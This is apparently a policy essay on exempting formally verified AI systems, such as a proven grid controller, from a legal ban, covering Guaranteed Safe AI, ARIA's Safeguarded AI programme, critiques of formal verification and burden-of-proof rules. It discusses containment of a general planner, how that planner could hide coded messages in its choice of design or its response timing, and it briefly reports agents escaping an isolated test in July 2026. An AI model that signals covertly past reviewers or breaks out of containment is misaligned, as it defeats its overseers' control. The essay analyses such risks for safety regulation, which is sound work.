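*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design for such proofs. The design adds three parts to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

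System F's controller has to match electricity supply to demand. Its specification might require the frequency of the grid's current to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, which it won't if supply and demand differ too much. The world model might allow demand to rise by up to 300 megawatts a minute. If the controller always keeps 400 megawatts of spare generation that can start within a minute, engineers can prove that supply will keep up with any rise the model allows, without having to predict actual demand.

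Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades them on scales.

| Part | Weak version | Much stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Rules for a limited property, written in a formal language |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A limit that the true probability of failure cannot exceed |

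A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, and people can read that program. They do not have to understand the proof itself, which may be enormous.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller whose proof covers n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 99.86% for a day and about 59% for a year.

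Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. Repeating the same proof daily would leave the yearly figure at 59%, so renewal helps only if engineers use new measurements to correct the model. The paper also recommends a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that can take over.

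### The Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, set out an earlier design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. It separates three jobs that a general agent would do together: modelling the world and people's wishes, planning, and acting in real time. People would review the world model much as programmers review each other's code, and representatives of those affected would decide whether to use a plan. One objection was that some component would still have to be a general AI. Dalrymple replied that this would be the planning stage, where formal specifications would constrain it. Eric Drexler's related *The Open Agency Model* describes the roles in such a system but not the systems that fill them. A ban would have to deal with those systems too, because a general planner might be illegal whatever its role.

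Dalrymple later called the 2022 draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme he led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

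ARIA has since stopped a competition to fund a team developing specialised AI for the programme. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and verification.

The agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved an early hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

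The results so far are modest. ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work and is testing tools with industrial partners. The evidence for verified software is stronger. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may yet produce something like System F's controller.

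### Conditions for a legal exemption

A legislature that wanted to use this design might exempt an AI system from a ban under seven conditions:

1. The developer has stated what the system will control, where, and every action it can take.
2. A regulator has approved the world model for that use.
3. The regulator has approved the safety specification, including the highest acceptable probability of failure.
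4. A checking program that the developer does not control has accepted the proof.
5. The operator can show that the running system is the one in the proof.
6. A separate monitor can hand control to a verified backup if conditions fall outside the world model.
7. The exemption ends on a fixed date, or earlier if anybody changes the system or its use without a new proof.

The first three conditions prevent developers from exempting a general agent by proving something trivial. A company might correctly prove that its agent never sends more than 100 emails an hour, but the agent could still break into a bank. The specification therefore has to cover every harmful effect the system could have, which is manageable only if the law also limits what the system can do.

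System F's controller could meet these conditions. Its developer would list the generators the controller can adjust, and officials would approve the frequency range and the assumptions about demand. If the operator connected a new wind farm, the controller would need a new proof. The seventh condition could cause trouble if engineers had to fix a security flaw overnight, so the law should let the backup run the grid while they prepare the proof.

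But an exemption matters only if the ban would otherwise cover the system, and most of the proposed definitions already exclude this controller. Its developer would still gain legal certainty, which is worth having when the penalty is prison. The exemption would matter more under a broad ban on autonomous software. General agents most need an exemption, but nobody knows how to write a complete safety specification for one.

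Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, made a similar objection in response to a defence of the approach. He said its advocates argue that proofs are important because of powerful AI, but rely on closed, well-understood domains to argue that proofs are feasible.

### The planner that designed the controller

The proof in System F covers only the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "agnostic" about how the AI is produced and contained, which lets engineers check a design without trusting whoever made it. But a ban on development applies to how an AI is made, and most of the proposals would prohibit System F's general planning model or require official permission for it.

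One way to keep the project legal is to license the planner and confine it. The licence could allow only a proposed controller and its proof to leave the laboratory, and only after an independent program had checked them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the aim as high-security containment for AI that may be too dangerous to use directly. The approach is not meant for AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles.

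Even a correct design could carry a hidden message, because the planner might choose among several correct designs according to a code. In a reply, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the design is the only correct answer. The planner could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

More than one grid controller design would usually meet the specification. If 1,024 designs did, the choice among them could convey 10 bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. Requiring the planner to submit the cheapest design, with ties settled alphabetically, would remove most of that freedom. Ammann would also accept a cap on the information in each choice. One reader replied that the time the AI took to answer could convey information too.

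Controlling the output does not make the planner safe to possess. Somebody might steal it, the laboratory might use it for something else, or it might escape, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026. British law has few rules on this so far. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on training, internal deployment and containment among the gaps in regulation.

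The other option is to restrict developers to narrow tools when they design controllers. Engineers already have programs that write simple software from a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would learn only mathematics and computer science, know little about the outside world, and interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Scientist AI is another candidate.

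A narrow tool might also search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves the error in the grid's frequency, x, every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each second, so the error must keep shrinking. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Nobody could write one by hand for a complicated grid, but Ammann explains that a small neural network can learn one, and a separate program then checks it.

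The main argument against allowing only narrow tools comes from ARIA's change of plan. The agency gave up on funding specialised AI because it expected general models to do the work, and it now builds tools for "fleets of AI agents". If those agents make verification affordable, banning them would also make verified systems scarcer and more expensive.

Still, a rule that allows only narrow tools fits the purpose of a ban better. A planner that can design any controller can probably help design a more powerful agent, and any laboratory that wanted such a planner could claim it was for work on power grids. If narrow tools proved too slow, a legislature could let a few laboratories use general models that existed before the ban, as MIRI's draft treaty would, without allowing anyone to train new ones.

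### Whether the proof matches the real world

Critics of the approach mostly accept that a computer can check a proof reliably, but they doubt that the proof establishes much about the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

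Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine will not make dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effect would require simulating the virus and a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Two replies make the problem smaller. Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by correctly predicting that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To rule out infection, scientists could check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the DNA if one could. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, offers a simpler proposal in which a safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and engineers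 would prove only that the machine cannot make anything else.

Both replies are reasonable, but both depend on the approved model or list being correct. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem, because a developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly.

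The controller is an easier case than a virus, and Ammann names electrical grids as a good fit for the approach and chatbots as a poor one. But a grid can also behave in ways its operators did not plan for. In August 2019, after lightning struck a British power line, a gas power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators lost output at almost the same time. The grid operator held about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the largest single failure it had planned for. The combined loss was much larger, and about a million customers lost power. A controller with a flawless proof of safety would not have prevented the blackout if the proof assumed that losses would never exceed that planned failure.

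Much of the proof's value therefore depends on who approves the world model. An energy regulator has engineers and decades of records, so it could probably judge a model of the grid. The specification also involves political choices, such as how much customers should pay for spare capacity and which districts lose power first in an emergency. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to deliberate over acceptable risks, and point out that a written specification at least gives people something definite to dispute.

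Inspectors would also have to confirm that the proof applies to the machine they are inspecting. Dickson doubts that anyone could check every wire and transistor, and concludes that proofs about physical systems need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware for this check. A signature can show that the control room is running the verified software, but not that a sensor is reading the right power line. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors could rerun the proof checker at home, but they would still have to visit the site.

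### What faster machine-checked proof changes

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. AI has since become much better at the mathematics, and by late 2026 it was producing computer-checked proofs of long-standing open problems. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an AI agent, Aristotle, that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

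This progress makes the fourth and seventh conditions much more practical. If an AI can prepare a new proof in an hour, a legislature can reasonably require one after every software update. Faster proofs also weaken the argument that verified systems will always reach the market late.

The other conditions benefit less from AI. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that building the model and the specification was harder. Ammann expects AI to help there too, by suggesting additions to a model or finding surprising cases that the specification allows. People would still have to approve the result. If AI produced 200 verified controllers a week, each with 50 pages of assumptions, officials would have 10,000 pages to read every week. The exemption would have very little value if they approved systems without time to consider those assumptions.

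### Exempting narrow tasks

A simpler exemption would cover narrow systems without requiring a proof. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act contains such an exemption for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit decisions. A system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task". The Act's examples of these tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

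Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether the exception applies and documents the reasons before selling the system. This is tolerable because a provider who wrongly applies the exception has usually skipped some safety duties for a product that was legal anyway. Under a ban, a company could use the same self-assessment to declare a forbidden system legal.

The exception also depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a very capable general agent could qualify if its provider intended it only to sort invoices. If a ban included this exception, the owner of System E could claim it for each agent separately. A narrowness exemption would therefore have to account for what the model could do under other instructions.

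With that change, an exemption for narrow systems would suit System A well. The protein model can do only one job, but its developer could not prove that nobody will ever misuse a prediction. A proof requirement would suit the controller in System F better. The controller is also narrow, but running a power grid is hardly a procedural task, and the AI Act lists safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk. To spare both systems, a ban would probably need to exempt narrow systems and require a proof where a mistake could be serious.

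### Who has to prove what

Under a ban with exceptions, the prosecution normally has to prove that a system meets the ban's definition, while the developer may have to prove that an exception applies. In *R v Edwards* (1975), the English Court of Appeal held that a man charged with selling alcohol without a licence had to prove that he had one. This burden is fair when the defendant can meet it by producing a document, so an AI law should base the exemption on a certificate issued in advance rather than a mathematical argument for a jury to assess.

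Under a licence-only regime, nobody could build a system above some threshold until the developer had satisfied a regulator that it was safe. The regime would contain no list of forbidden systems. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this burden of proof for sufficiently risky or capable AI, as in aviation and nuclear power. As a reason to demand more than a good record in tests, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

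A ban and a licence-only regime differ most when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous. If experts disagreed about whether a system met the definition of a general agent, a firm that trained it would probably be acquitted under a ban. A licence-only regime would prevent the firm from starting training until it had resolved the doubt.

Licensing still needs a definition of which projects have to apply. That definition can be cruder than the one in a ban, because a harmless project caught by mistake loses some time and money, but its developers can get a licence and build it without risking prison. However, the regulator could also license a general agent, and companies and ministers would press it to do so. A legislature that never wants a general agent built should ban it in the statute, so that only a new law could allow it.

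| System | Exempt by proof | Exempt as narrow | Under a licence-only regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | Unlikely, because nobody can model every use of its predictions | Yes | Easy to license |
| B, the question-answerer | No, because nobody can specify safe answers to every question | No | Hard to license |
| C, the tool-using agent | No | No | Harder than B |
| D, the retrained open model | No | No | The second firm must apply first, if the threshold covers it |
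| E, the agent team | No | Only if the law goes by assigned jobs | The owner must show that the whole team is safe |
| F, the verified grid controller | Controller yes, planning model no | Controller probably, planning model no | Controller easy to license, planning model perhaps under containment |

A licence threshold based on training compute would have to be very low to cover the second firm's work on System D. Many harmless projects would then also have to apply, and the regulator would need a quick way to approve them. Most could use a short form for narrow systems, and the regulator's engineers would examine the proofs and models for the rest.
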